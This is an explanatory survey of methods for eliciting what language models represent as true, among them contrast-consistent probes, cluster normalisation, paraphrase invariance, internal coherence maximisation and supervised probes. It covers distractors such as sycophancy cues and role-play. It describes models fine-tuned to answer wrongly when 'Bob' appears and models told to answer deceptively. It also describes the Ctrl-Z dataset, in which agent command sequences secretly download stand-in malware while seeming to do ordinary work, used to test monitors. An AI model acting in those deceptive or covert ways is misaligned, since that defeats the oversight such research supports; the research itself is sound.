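Some readers of the DeepMind work questioned whether Chinchilla had any knowledge of its own to find. Chinchilla is a base model, trained only to predict text. One commenter argued that such a model contains only simulations of the people and processes that write text. In this view, the closest thing to the model's own knowledge would be a general estimate of what is true, which later layers adjust to fit whoever seems to be writing. The commenter expected this estimate to appear about halfway through the layers.

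Another commenter replied with a story in which a mother bakes cookies that her children want to eat, but their father has already secretly eaten them all. To predict what happens when the children reach the kitchen, a model has to represent that the cookies are gone, although the children believe otherwise. The commenter argued that it would be simpler to keep one picture of reality and store each person's beliefs as small deviations from it than to build a separate picture for everyone. The first commenter accepted much of this but doubted that a model would store general facts about the world in a recognisably different way from, say, the established lore about vampires.

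The reply makes it plausible that base models represent what is true separately from what people believe, but this representation may not be the most salient one at the token where a probe reads the activations.

One of the DeepMind researchers agreed that relying mostly on a base model was a significant limitation, but expected similar problems in models trained to act as agents. They had chosen Chinchilla for technical and organisational reasons.

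Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters while it learns to predict text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. This would fit both sides of the exchange, because a chat model would have a main character whose knowledge one could try to elicit, but might still be able to simulate the others.

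### Role-play in newer models

Two studies from 2026 tested how taking on a role affects a chat model's representation of truth. Both relied mainly on supervised probes, so they show what information would be available to an unsupervised method.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3, a chat model with 27 billion parameters, to separate right from wrong answers to general yes/no questions. Some of the training data came from conversations in which the user announces an "opposite day", so that the probe would not simply detect which answer the model was about to give.

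They then placed an existing conversation before the questions, as though the model had taken part in it. In one conversation, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In another, a chatbot talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The probe still worked on general questions, but on questions related to the conversation it scored wrong answers as more factual than right ones. In a scripted argument between two chatbots about whether they are conscious, the scores switched back and forth depending on whose turn it was.

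Gemma's own answers shifted too. It answered 78% of the chakra questions correctly with no preceding text, but none correctly after the conversation. The effect was much weaker after science fiction stories that the model had supposedly written at the user's request, and a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed little change. The authors interpret the reversals as role-play rather than a change in the model's beliefs.

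They also tested CCS. With no prior conversation, it usually labelled the questions better than chance. After a long conversation, it usually did worse than chance on the related questions and was not always reliable even on general ones. This result is closer than the Alice experiments to the failure Farquhar and colleagues predicted, because nobody inserted a random opinion into the prompts. However, the researchers tried only a few conversations and did not show that the model uses the direction the probe reads.

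*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found the opposite in a different setting. The researchers gave models the roles of historical figures through prompts, examples or further training, and applied truth probes to false claims that the person would have believed. For Darwin, one such claim is that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves.

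On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. After training on 300 answers in a character's voice, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as that character in 98% of its replies to questions about who it was, but the probe's output for claims the character would have believed moved only 0.05 towards true. More intensive character training moved it by 0.12. When a user challenged such a claim after the model had asserted it, the model defended the claim only 14% of the time after the lighter training, compared with 62% after the more intensive training.

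These results may be compatible with Gemma's reversals. The conversations given to Gemma contained arguments about the claims that the questions then tested, whereas the historical roles mostly implied a general outlook. Gemma's representation of general facts also stayed largely stable. The location of the statement is a less likely explanation for the difference, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the claims from the user's turn to the model's.

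Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate false claims a character would have believed from false claims the character would have rejected. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003), so a supervised probe can distinguish what is true from what a character would endorse. But both features are linear, which counts against Varma's suggestion that only a model's own beliefs might be linear.

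## Changes meant to remove distractors

CCS and PCA fail on the banana and shed prompts because normalisation does not remove the product of the random-word and answer-word features. A researcher who knows about the random word can remove this product by normalising the prompts ending in "Banana" and those ending in "Shed" separately. This does not help with distractors that nobody has noticed, which are the harder problem.

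### Cluster-norm

Laurito and colleagues developed cluster-norm to find such groups of prompts automatically. It has four steps:

1. Average the two activations of each contrast pair.
2. Sort the averages into clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and determines the number of clusters itself.
3. Normalise the x⁺ activations and the x⁻ activations separately within each cluster.
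4. Train CCS or run PCA on the result as usual.

The earlier example with four numbers per activation shows why this works. The numbers stand for the answer word, the random word, whether the two words match, and whether the text is true. The table leaves out the rescaling.

| Review | Random word | Average of the two halves | Difference, all prompts normalised together | Difference, each cluster normalised separately |
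|---|---|---|---|---|
| I loved this movie. | Shed | (0, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 4, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 2) |
| I loved this movie. | Banana | (0, −3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −4, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 2) |
| I hated this movie. | Shed | (0, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 4, −2) | (0, 0, 0, −2) |
| I hated this movie. | Banana | (0, −3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −4, −2) | (0, 0, 0, −2) |

Anything that reverses with the answer word cancels in the averages. This leaves only the random word, which splits the prompts into two clusters. Within the Shed cluster, whether the two words match depends only on the answer word, so it is the same for every x⁺, and subtracting the cluster's mean removes it.

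Laurito and colleagues tested the method on film reviews with Mistral-7B:

| Prompts | Method | Standard normalisation | Cluster-norm | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA on contrast differences | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA on contrast differences | 68% | 69% | 85% |

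With random words, cluster-norm closed about 60–70% of the gap to the ceiling. Part of the remaining gap may come from the test procedure. The researchers wanted probes that also work on texts outside the training clusters, so they used cluster-norm only on the training reviews and normalised the test reviews as one group. The random word therefore still affects the test differences. A probe ignores it only if the probe's direction is at right angles to the distractor's, and training does not ensure this.

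The results with Alice's opinion are harder to interpret. Under standard normalisation, most CCS probes were at chance on sentiment, but only a few followed Alice's opinion. Something else probably interfered, so the rise to 77% accuracy does not show that cluster-norm removed the opinion. PCA hardly improved. On five other models, cluster-norm usually helped, though less than it had with random words, and on Phi-2 it made the probes worse.

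Laurito and colleagues could not test cluster-norm on the prompts that only imply Alice's opinion, because the distractor did not mislead the probes there. Most CCS probes still gave the correct topic for company texts, and PCA was right on all of them. The distractor did change the models' own answers, lowering accuracy on company texts from 96% to 39% for Mistral-7B and from 97% to 17% for Llama-3-8B. In these models, at least, the probes were not simply detecting the answer the model would predict next. Laurito and colleagues suspect that their result differs from Farquhar and colleagues' because Chinchilla is about ten times larger and represents Alice's bias more clearly.

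### When the clusters are wrong

In the earlier notation, the activation is the sum s·u₁ + b·u₂ + (s·b)·u₃ + (s·y)·u₄ + y·u₅, where s stands for the answer word, b for the distractor and y for the right answer. The average of the two halves is

b·u₂ + y·u₅

Cluster-norm's clusters depend on u₂, but u₃ causes the harm. A distractor with a short u₂ and a long u₃ barely affects the averages but dominates the differences, so cluster-norm leaves it in place.

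Some distractors, such as how pleasant an answer is, vary by degree and do not form clusters. Having several distractors at once causes a different problem, because ten independent two-valued features divide the prompts into 1,024 groups, which can leave few prompts in each. Laurito and colleagues allowed clusters as small as five pairs. If the labels are balanced, five reviews in a cluster have a 1 in 16 chance of all sharing the same sentiment, and normalising that cluster then removes truth completely.

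The term y·u₅ is a bigger problem, because both halves share the review and the model can represent the review's sentiment before it reads the answer word. Laurito and colleagues argue that the averages carry no information about truth, because truth has opposite signs in the two halves, but this holds only for the truth of the text. If u₅ is longer than u₂, the reviews may cluster by sentiment. Every review in a cluster then has the same y, so normalisation removes truth from the difference and leaves the distractor, 2b·u₃.

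Laurito and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation and report that it seems to hold in practice. Their accuracies on the film reviews support this, since the probes would have had nothing to find if the clusters had matched the sentiment. But a partial match would also weaken the truth signal. If Alice were right about 90% of the reviews and the prompts clustered by her opinion, each cluster would be 90% positive or 90% negative, and truth would keep only 36% of its variance by the formula 4p(1 − p).

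Cluster-norm does not reduce the effect of instruction wording either. Laurito and colleagues repeated the TruthfulQA experiment on CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements, because they thought too many TruthfulQA questions were ambiguous. PCA reached 66% with the default prompt and 79% with either set of instructions, whichever normalisation they used.

### Consistency across negation

Unlike cluster-norm, which changes the activations, another approach tests whether a probe's answers stay consistent when the question is rewritten. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) did this for negation and other forms of opposition in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*.

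They wrote pairs of statements, one safe and one harmful. In some pairs, one statement is the negation of the other. Other pairs express opposite views in different words, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". They appended "Yes" and "No" to each statement and trained an ordinary CCS probe, which gives four probabilities per pair. From these they calculated two numbers:

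Contradiction Index = p(safe, Yes) · p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) · p(harmful, No)

Polar Consistency = ±½ {[p(safe, Yes) − p(harmful, No)]² + [p(safe, No) − p(harmful, Yes)]²}

The Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Polar Consistency is close to zero when the probe accepts one statement as strongly as it rejects the other. It is negative if the "Yes" texts favour one statement and the "No" texts favour the other.

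The table applies the formulas to four probes. The first two rows are Sadiekh and colleagues' own illustrations.

| What the probe tracks | Safe, Yes | Safe, No | Harmful, Yes | Harmful, No | Polar Consistency | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Prefers the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
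| A random word that both statements share | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Whether the statement contains "not" | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.04 |

The check would expose "Banana" and "Shed" without labels if both statements in a pair end in the same word. It would miss a feature that reverses under negation, such as the presence of "not", and the probe that detects "not" has the best scores in the table. Sadiekh and colleagues placed "not" in about half of the harmful statements and half of the safe ones, so such a probe would be about 50% accurate. They analysed only layers where accuracy was at least 62.5%, which excludes this probe, but calculating accuracy requires labels.

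The tests covered 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, 28% of layers separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy, compared with 1.6% of layers in smaller models. Replacing "not" with the meaningless "ttt" changed the two metrics by about 0.3 on average in the larger models, while switching between the datasets with meaningful opposites changed them by less than 0.1, so the probes were sensitive to the negation. Instruction-tuned models were also more consistent than base models.

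Even in layers with at least 75% accuracy, the median Contradiction Index was 0.41. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text scores 0.50, so these probes were only slightly less contradictory than an uninformative one. Sadiekh and colleagues state that they aimed to evaluate CCS probes, not improve them. Their method can flag some distractors but does not remove any.

### Consistency across paraphrases

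Nora Belrose, Alex Mallen and others at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built consistency across paraphrases into the search itself. Their method is called VINC, for variance, invariance and negative covariance, and the version VINC-S, published in 2024, adds optional supervision. It needs several paraphrases of every statement and of its negation, and gives each direction a score:

score = α × variance + β × invariance + γ × negative covariance + σ × supervision

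The researcher chooses the four weights. Let each statement's average mean the average activation over its paraphrases.

- **Variance** is how much the averages differ between statements, calculated for each half of the contrast pairs and added up.
- **Invariance** is minus the variance among paraphrases of the same statement, so it is highest when all of them have the same projection.
- **Negative covariance** is large when the averages of the two halves move in opposite directions.
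- **Supervision** rewards a large distance between the average true statement and the average false one. Without labels, its weight is zero.

With equal weights on variance and negative covariance and zero weight on the other terms, the method reduces to PCA on contrast differences. The best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, so the method needs no random starting point. Schouten and Bloem's later scores don't need one either.

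Whether paraphrasing removes a distractor depends on whether the paraphrases vary it. In the example with four numbers, the projections of x⁺ and x⁻ are 2 and −2 along the random word's direction (or −2 and 2 for the other word), and 1 and −1 along truth's. With all weights equal to one and no labels, the scores are:

| Direction | Each review appears once with each word | Each review always has the same word |
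|---|---|---|
| Random word | −8 | 16 |
| Truth | 4 | 4 |

If each review appears with both words, the word's effect cancels in the averages and the invariance term penalises what remains. If all paraphrases of a review end in "Shed", invariance does nothing and the method still finds the random word. Rewriting the review would leave that word unchanged unless someone thought to vary it. Paraphrases also preserve meaning, including a character's opinion or how pleasant an answer is.

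### Quirky models

EleutherAI tested VINC-S on models trained to give wrong answers in some contexts. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes these models. Eight base models were fine-tuned on each of 12 tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentions "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it mentions "Bob". In the addition task, for example, when the prompt mentions Bob, the model accepts a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high.

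In the main test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. They measured how much of the gap between two reference scores each probe recovered. The lower score was an AUROC of 0.53, from a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers, and the upper was 0.87, from a probe trained on correct labels and tested on Alice's hard questions. A probe that scores 0.79 recovers about three quarters of the gap.

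| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% | not tested |
| Difference between the true and false averages, on contrast pairs | 72% | not tested |
| PCA on contrast differences | 54% | 36% |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |

The supervised probes did better than the unsupervised methods, which lost much of their accuracy when trained on all questions. This undercuts an advantage the unsupervised methods have in theory, which is that they can train on exactly the questions a researcher wants answered, including those nobody can label. One likely reason for the loss is that the answer the model is about to give matches the right answer on Alice's prompts but differs from it on Bob's, so adding Bob's prompts gives the methods another feature to find. The unsupervised methods' better results also relied on a kind of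 label, because someone had to know which prompts were easy and trustworthy.

The unsupervised probes had an advantage in that they rarely switched to Bob's answers, and their accuracy on Alice's easy questions predicted their accuracy on Bob's hard ones well. Supervised probes were less predictable, and those from late layers sometimes followed the model's wrong output. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer where a probe reaches 95% of its best improvement over chance on the kind of question it was trained on.

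Another test accidentally introduced a distractor in the form of varied wording, which any real collection of questions has. Instead of using one prompt format, the researchers assigned each question at random to one of ten or more. On Mistral-7B, the share of the gap that CCS recovered fell from 67% to −1%, and the share that PCA recovered fell from 59% to 6%. Logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. When every prompt ended by asking whether the statement is factually correct, CCS rose back to 52% and PCA to 64%.

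VINC-S was expected to help with distractors, but the gains were small. With the shared final question, its best settings had an AUROC of 0.648 on Bob's hard questions, averaged over all layers, compared with 0.63 for the difference between the true and false averages and 0.611 for PCA on contrast differences. Paraphrase invariance was at most slightly useful. Labels helped no more than the variance term did, and the negative covariance term, which rewards consistency, lowered the average AUROC over layers. EleutherAI call the project's empirical side largely unsuccessful. They also note that during fine-tuning the models never saw text with an answer already filled in, so the benchmark may not suit methods based on contrast pairs.

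### What labels add

According to *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025), an unsupervised probe relies on the wanted feature being the most salient difference between the two sides of a contrast pair, while a supervised probe only needs the feature to be present. In the paper's experiments on judging chatbot replies, accuracy changed smoothly from layer to layer for supervised probes but abruptly for unsupervised ones.

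*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised probes with CCS on TruthfulQA. The supervised probes had AUROCs of 0.80 on GPT-2, 0.92 on Mistral-7B and 0.94 on Qwen2-7B, while CCS had 0.54, 0.85 and 0.80. A small number of labels gave most of the benefit. On GPT-2, a classifier that compares each activation with the average activations for correct and incorrect answers reached 0.69 with 25 labelled examples and 0.76 with 100.

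However, a probe trained on labels from one dataset may not work on another. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on three other datasets, where the average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. On HaluEval, a benchmark of invented answers, these probes scored below chance, although probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The directions learned from the two datasets were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity 0.08). Training on several datasets together raised the average for Qwen2-7B from 0.66 to 0.91 but hardly changed it for GPT-2.

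### Supervised probes that find unused directions

A supervised probe may also accurately decode information that the model's later layers never use, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. Two experiments from 2026 tested this by changing the activations and observing the model's output.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a supervised truth probe for Gemma-2-9B and gave the model factual statements with instructions to answer deceptively. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top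 100 of both rankings.

Removing the shared features reversed the model's answer on 13–27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12%, 8.5% and 1%, so the probe-only features have some effect on the output. Removing the shared features did not make the model honest. In a check of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 reversals went from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct.

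Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how a probe can come to rely on unused directions. They studied linear regression, which predicts a number, such as a person's year of birth. If the activations' principal components serve as coordinates, the weight the regression gives to each one is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a direction in which activations barely move can get a large weight from a small accidental covariance. For example, a direction with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.01 gets a weight of 100, while a direction with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 2 gets 0.5. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become about 0.1 and 0.49.

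They trained such probes on Llama-2-7B and tested them by copying an activation's value along the probe's direction from one person's prompt to another's. If the model uses that direction, its prediction of the birth decade should change accordingly. The error after this intervention was 13.7 with the unpenalised probe, the same as with no intervention. It was 7.1 with the best penalty and 6.4 with a direction trained directly to change the output. Testing the unpenalised probe on new people also revealed the problem, because its prediction error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. In a toy transformer, however, an unpenalised probe predicted well on new data even though intervening along its direction had almost no effect on the output.

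These results concern one language model and a numerical target, and Emneby and colleagues did not test the logistic probes common in research on truth. But the results show that supervised and unsupervised probes can fail in opposite ways. PCA picks out the directions that vary most, while an unpenalised regression can put most of its weight on directions that hardly vary.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, found that logistic probes can also rely on high-variance distractors. Training tends to find directions that separate the training labels with small weights, and large-scale features need the smallest weights. To counter this, they whiten the activations, rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated.

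In their main example, a distractor is five times as large as the real feature and matches the label in 90% of training examples. Their formula for large datasets gives the whitened probe a weight of about 0.97 on the real feature and about 0.004 on the distractor, so the distractor contributes only about 2% as much to the output despite its size. The labels can separate the two because the distractor is sometimes wrong. As its agreement with the labels approaches 100%, the weights become about 0.5 for the real feature and 0.1 for the distractor. The distractor's larger size then makes the two contributions equal, and they cancel whenever the features disagree on new data.

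Whitening can be done without knowing the distractor, but it also amplifies the nearly constant directions that Emneby and colleagues warn about. Holstege and colleagues saw this problem when the number of dimensions was close to the number of examples, and they limit it by adjusting the smallest variances. Whitening would not fix PCA on contrast differences, because PCA ranks directions by variance and whitening gives them all the same variance.

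### Known and unknown distractors

A researcher who knows the distractor can remove it without any of these methods, by normalising each group separately or by writing every question with each version of the distractor. For a distractor that nobody has noticed, the outcome depends on what kind it is:

| Unnoticed distractor | Cluster-norm | Paraphrase invariance | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
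| Random word at the end of the prompt | Largely removes it if the prompts cluster by word | Fails unless the paraphrases happen to vary the word | Work if the word is unrelated to the labels |
| Varied prompt formats | Untested | Targets it, with little gain so far | Worked on the quirky models |
| A character's stated opinion | Helped CCS but not PCA | Fails, because paraphrases keep the opinion | Work if the character is sometimes wrong |
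| What most people believe | Could remove truth as well | Fails, because paraphrases keep the meaning | Fail if the labels follow the same beliefs |

Cluster-norm is the only one of these changes that removes a distractor without labels or knowledge of what the distractor is, and the evidence for it is strongest for random words, the least realistic case. Labelled examples work in more cases, because a probe can learn to ignore an unidentified feature as long as it varies independently of the labels. Common beliefs seldom vary independently of the labels, because they are nearly always correct on questions easy enough to label reliably.

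## Tests on more realistic distractors and newer methods

Since 2025, much of the work on eliciting knowledge without labels has shifted from activations to the model's own answers. The model labels a set of questions, and researchers use the labeled questions as worked examples in a prompt or as training data. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested this approach, alongside CCS and PCA, on distractors more realistic than random words.

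### Internal coherence maximization

Jiaxin Wen and co-workers, most of them at Anthropic, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM) in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. It searches for a set of labels that a base model can easily predict from one another. Each set gets a score:

U = α × predictability − conflicts

To measure predictability, the researchers take each example in turn, put all the others into the prompt with their labels, and record the log probability the model gives to the remaining label. They then add these up. The conflicts term counts pairs of labels that break a simple rule, for example by marking two different answers to the same question as correct. The weight α starts at 50.

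The researchers illustrate the score with four claims. Claim 1 is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and claim 2 is the reverse. Claim 3 is that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and claim 4 is the reverse. Their table uses invented probabilities to show how three sets of labels would score.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | 50 × predictability | Conflicts | Score |
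|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.9 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, False, True | 0.4 | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The labels in the second row are hard to predict from one another because they mark lying as acceptable but cheating as wrong. The labels in the third row contain two contradictions, since the formula counts each conflict in both directions. They still score best because identical labels are easy to predict and each conflict lowers the score only slightly. The researchers found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their search repairs them directly.

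The search starts from about eight examples with random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, given the current labels, and resolves any conflict by trying every consistent combination. It keeps the new label if the score rises and sometimes keeps it if the score falls, though this becomes less likely as the search goes on. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and about a 4% chance at the 256th. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape poor starting labels.

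The researchers used the labels to prompt or fine-tune Llama 3.1. They used the 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K, where the task is to judge whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct, and the 70-billion-parameter model for TruthfulQA and Alpaca.

| Task | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with human or reference labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67% |
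| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63% |
| Alpaca (which reply is better) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53% |
| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | not tested |

Five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time on the blog posts, so ICM recovered an ability that people could not have taught the model with their labels.

The team also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained its reward model, which scores replies during reinforcement learning, on 5,000 pairs of replies labelled by ICM. This reward model was less accurate on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels. The resulting assistant still performed as well on average as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

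Random errors in the same number of labels did more damage than ICM's errors, which suggests that ICM's mistakes follow a pattern that fits the model's understanding of the task.

### Coherent labels that are not about truth

The team designed one task that ICM should fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, counted that poem as the better one, and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The researchers conclude that it can elicit only concepts that are salient to the model. The rule is simple, and labels that follow it would be easy to predict from one another, but nothing in the question would lead the search towards it.

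The team says mutual predictability addresses the problem that Farquhar and colleagues identified, that many features besides truth are logically consistent. It rules out most of them. For example, labels from coin tosses can reach zero CCS loss, but they would score badly on mutual predictability because one toss can't be predicted from the others. Labels that follow "Banana" and "Shed" would still score well if the model detected the pattern. ICM guards against them mainly because "True" and "False" have meanings for the model, which favours labels that fit those meanings. This also lets ICM tell which group is true, which CCS cannot do.

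Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, use an example about sauces to explain what such a search optimises. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The rest choose mustard or something else for burgers and ketchup or something else for fries, with 17.5% choosing each of the four combinations. Mayonnaise is the least popular choice for either food (30%, against 35% for each alternative), but mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination. A search for coherence therefore selects it, although choosing the most popular sauce for each food separately would not.

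Their theory covers several methods that improve a model without feedback, including, approximately, ICM. It predicts that these methods work when the pretrained model is a good approximation of the process that generates the correct answers. If a mistaken set of beliefs is more probable as a whole than the truth, optimising for coherence will favour the mistaken set.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) deliberately used ICM to recover opinions. The prompt named a group, such as Republicans or the people of Turkey, and ICM labeled survey questions as that group would answer them. With these labels as examples, Llama 3.1 70B predicted US political groups' answers to new questions with 81.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% when the examples had the groups' real answers. Accuracy was about eight points lower when the example labels were equally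 accurate but less coherent.

This supports the worry that a model can represent many coherent sets of beliefs. The DeepMind researchers had failed to confirm that worry with CCS and political statements, but ICM had the advantage of a prompt that named the group. ICM also needs a capable model that knows the group well. With OLMo-3-7B, predictions were worse with ICM's examples than with no examples on three of four datasets. The 70-billion-parameter model predicted Nigeria poorly, but four human labels on the questions where ICM was least certain raised accuracy to 70%, compared with 42% for four labels on randomly chosen questions.

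### Bootstrapped few-shot prompting

ICM is expensive because each step requires recalculating the probability of every label collected so far, so the cost grows with the square of the number of examples. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tested which parts of it matter. Their cheaper alternative is bootstrapped few-shot prompting, where "few-shot" means that the prompt contains some worked examples:

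1. Ask the model to label some questions without any examples.
2. Put eight of these questions into a prompt with the model's labels, half "True" and half "False", and use it to label another set of questions.
3. Use up to 128 of the new labels as examples for the final predictions.

Prompting with randomly labeled examples recovered between 53% and 93% of the difference between prompting without examples and prompting with many correctly labeled ones, depending on the dataset. The examples show the model what kind of task it faces, whether or not their labels are right. Bootstrapping combined with a consistency rule recovered 83–100% of the difference and labeled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, while ICM took hours to label 256.

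Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code and settings, the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search finished. Stopping at the peak would require correct labels to locate it.

ICM's result on TruthfulQA may also be inflated, because the consistency rule there used the reference answers. For a question about the biggest European city that does not host a national government, the dataset gives the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg the same reference label. The rule required all four to be labeled true or all four false, so one obviously wrong answer could determine the labels of the others. The rule probably doesn't explain the whole result, since Wen's team reported only moderately worse results on TruthfulQA without it.

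When the researchers increased the training sets from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, training on correct labels gave about ten points more accuracy, but the unsupervised methods gained little or fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a model can learn something new from many correct labels, but not from labels it generates itself.

They also tried a probe trained on mutual predictability, which performed about as well as CCS. They thought both methods reward a wide separation between two groups of activations, which would make this version of ICM vulnerable to the same distractors. They expected all these methods to do worse on messier data, and several of the researchers worked with Canavan to test this.

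### Cues added to maths solutions

Canavan and colleagues used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Their prompting methods were zero-shot questions, examples with random labels, and bootstrapping, which they used instead of ICM because it gives similar accuracy and takes less compute. Their probes included CCS, PCA on contrast differences, and easy-to-hard training, with number comparisons as the labelled easy questions.

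In the first test, each prompt contained a GSM8K question with one correct and one incorrect solution. The model had to judge whether the first solution was more correct than the second. The researchers added a cue to one solution, chosen at random, and measured the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Cue | What changed | Loss of accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user said that a professor had given this solution's answer | More than 10 points |
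| Punctuation | The solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Less than 5 points |
| Tense | The solution was in the past or future tense | Less than 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues propose that the sycophancy cue did the most damage because it is the most salient to the model, but they did not measure salience separately, for instance by computing the variance along each cue's direction.

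The professor's opinion resembles Alice's in the 2023 experiments, but the professor gave a number and never used the words "True" or "False". A probe that only checked whether the answer word had appeared earlier could not detect this opinion. The methods must have picked up something closer to agreement with the professor, though this may only be a match between two numbers.

Cluster-norm did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA on these prompts. This may be because the professor's answer differs from question to question, so the prompts may not form two clusters as they do with "Banana" and "Shed".

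### Political statements and offensive comments

The other distractors were already in the data. LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political stance.

The researchers chose which label to ask for by changing one line of the prompt, which described the statement as either politically left-wing or factually correct. When they asked about politics, every method's predictions matched the political labels better than the factual ones, as they should. When they asked about factual correctness, the predictions of every method except ensembles of PCA components still matched the political labels better.

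The probe trained on number comparisons also failed in this way, although that dataset contains no politics. Training with correct labels on this easy task did not make the probe ignore a feature that never varied in the training data.

An 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many of these statements are true, since some take research to check. A reader can often guess the speaker's politics from the wording, so the methods could have followed politics because the activations held little information about truth. But the PCA ensembles agreed more with the factual labels, so the activations held at least some of that information.

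Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers of every method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. When the prompt asked about toxicity, the answers were good and matched the toxicity labels better than the explicitness labels.

These two datasets come closest so far to testing a distractor that nobody planted. They also show that a clear instruction in the prompt, which is a researcher's only means of control without labels, does not reliably determine which feature the method finds.

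### Unbalanced training sets

Another test varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training data from 0% to 100%. Normalisation should remove truth completely at both extremes, as it does when every film review is positive. As expected, CCS and PCA did much worse than on balanced data when all the solutions were correct, but the researchers were surprised that both methods did as well or better when all were incorrect.

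They offer no explanation. A shortage of true examples lowers the variance of truth as much as an equal shortage of false ones, so variance cannot account for the difference. The model may have represented many of the incorrect solutions as correct, since other language models had written them and some were probably convincing. If so, the training set would still have contained a mix of solutions that the model represented as correct and as incorrect.

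The second dataset, Ctrl-Z, was more realistic. It contains sequences of ten computer commands, written mostly by GPT-4o mini. In the malicious sequences, the model tried to download and run a harmless stand-in for malware while appearing to do an ordinary task. Someone monitoring real systems would have many safe examples and few or no malicious ones, so the researchers used training sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe.

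When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 except easy-to-hard training, which does not use this training set. Its probe, trained on number comparisons, reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the smaller one, where CCS had reached 0.75 with balanced data.

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a blog post about the study, attributes the low scores on balanced data partly to features such as answer length. Safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths, so length could mislead a probe but not help it.

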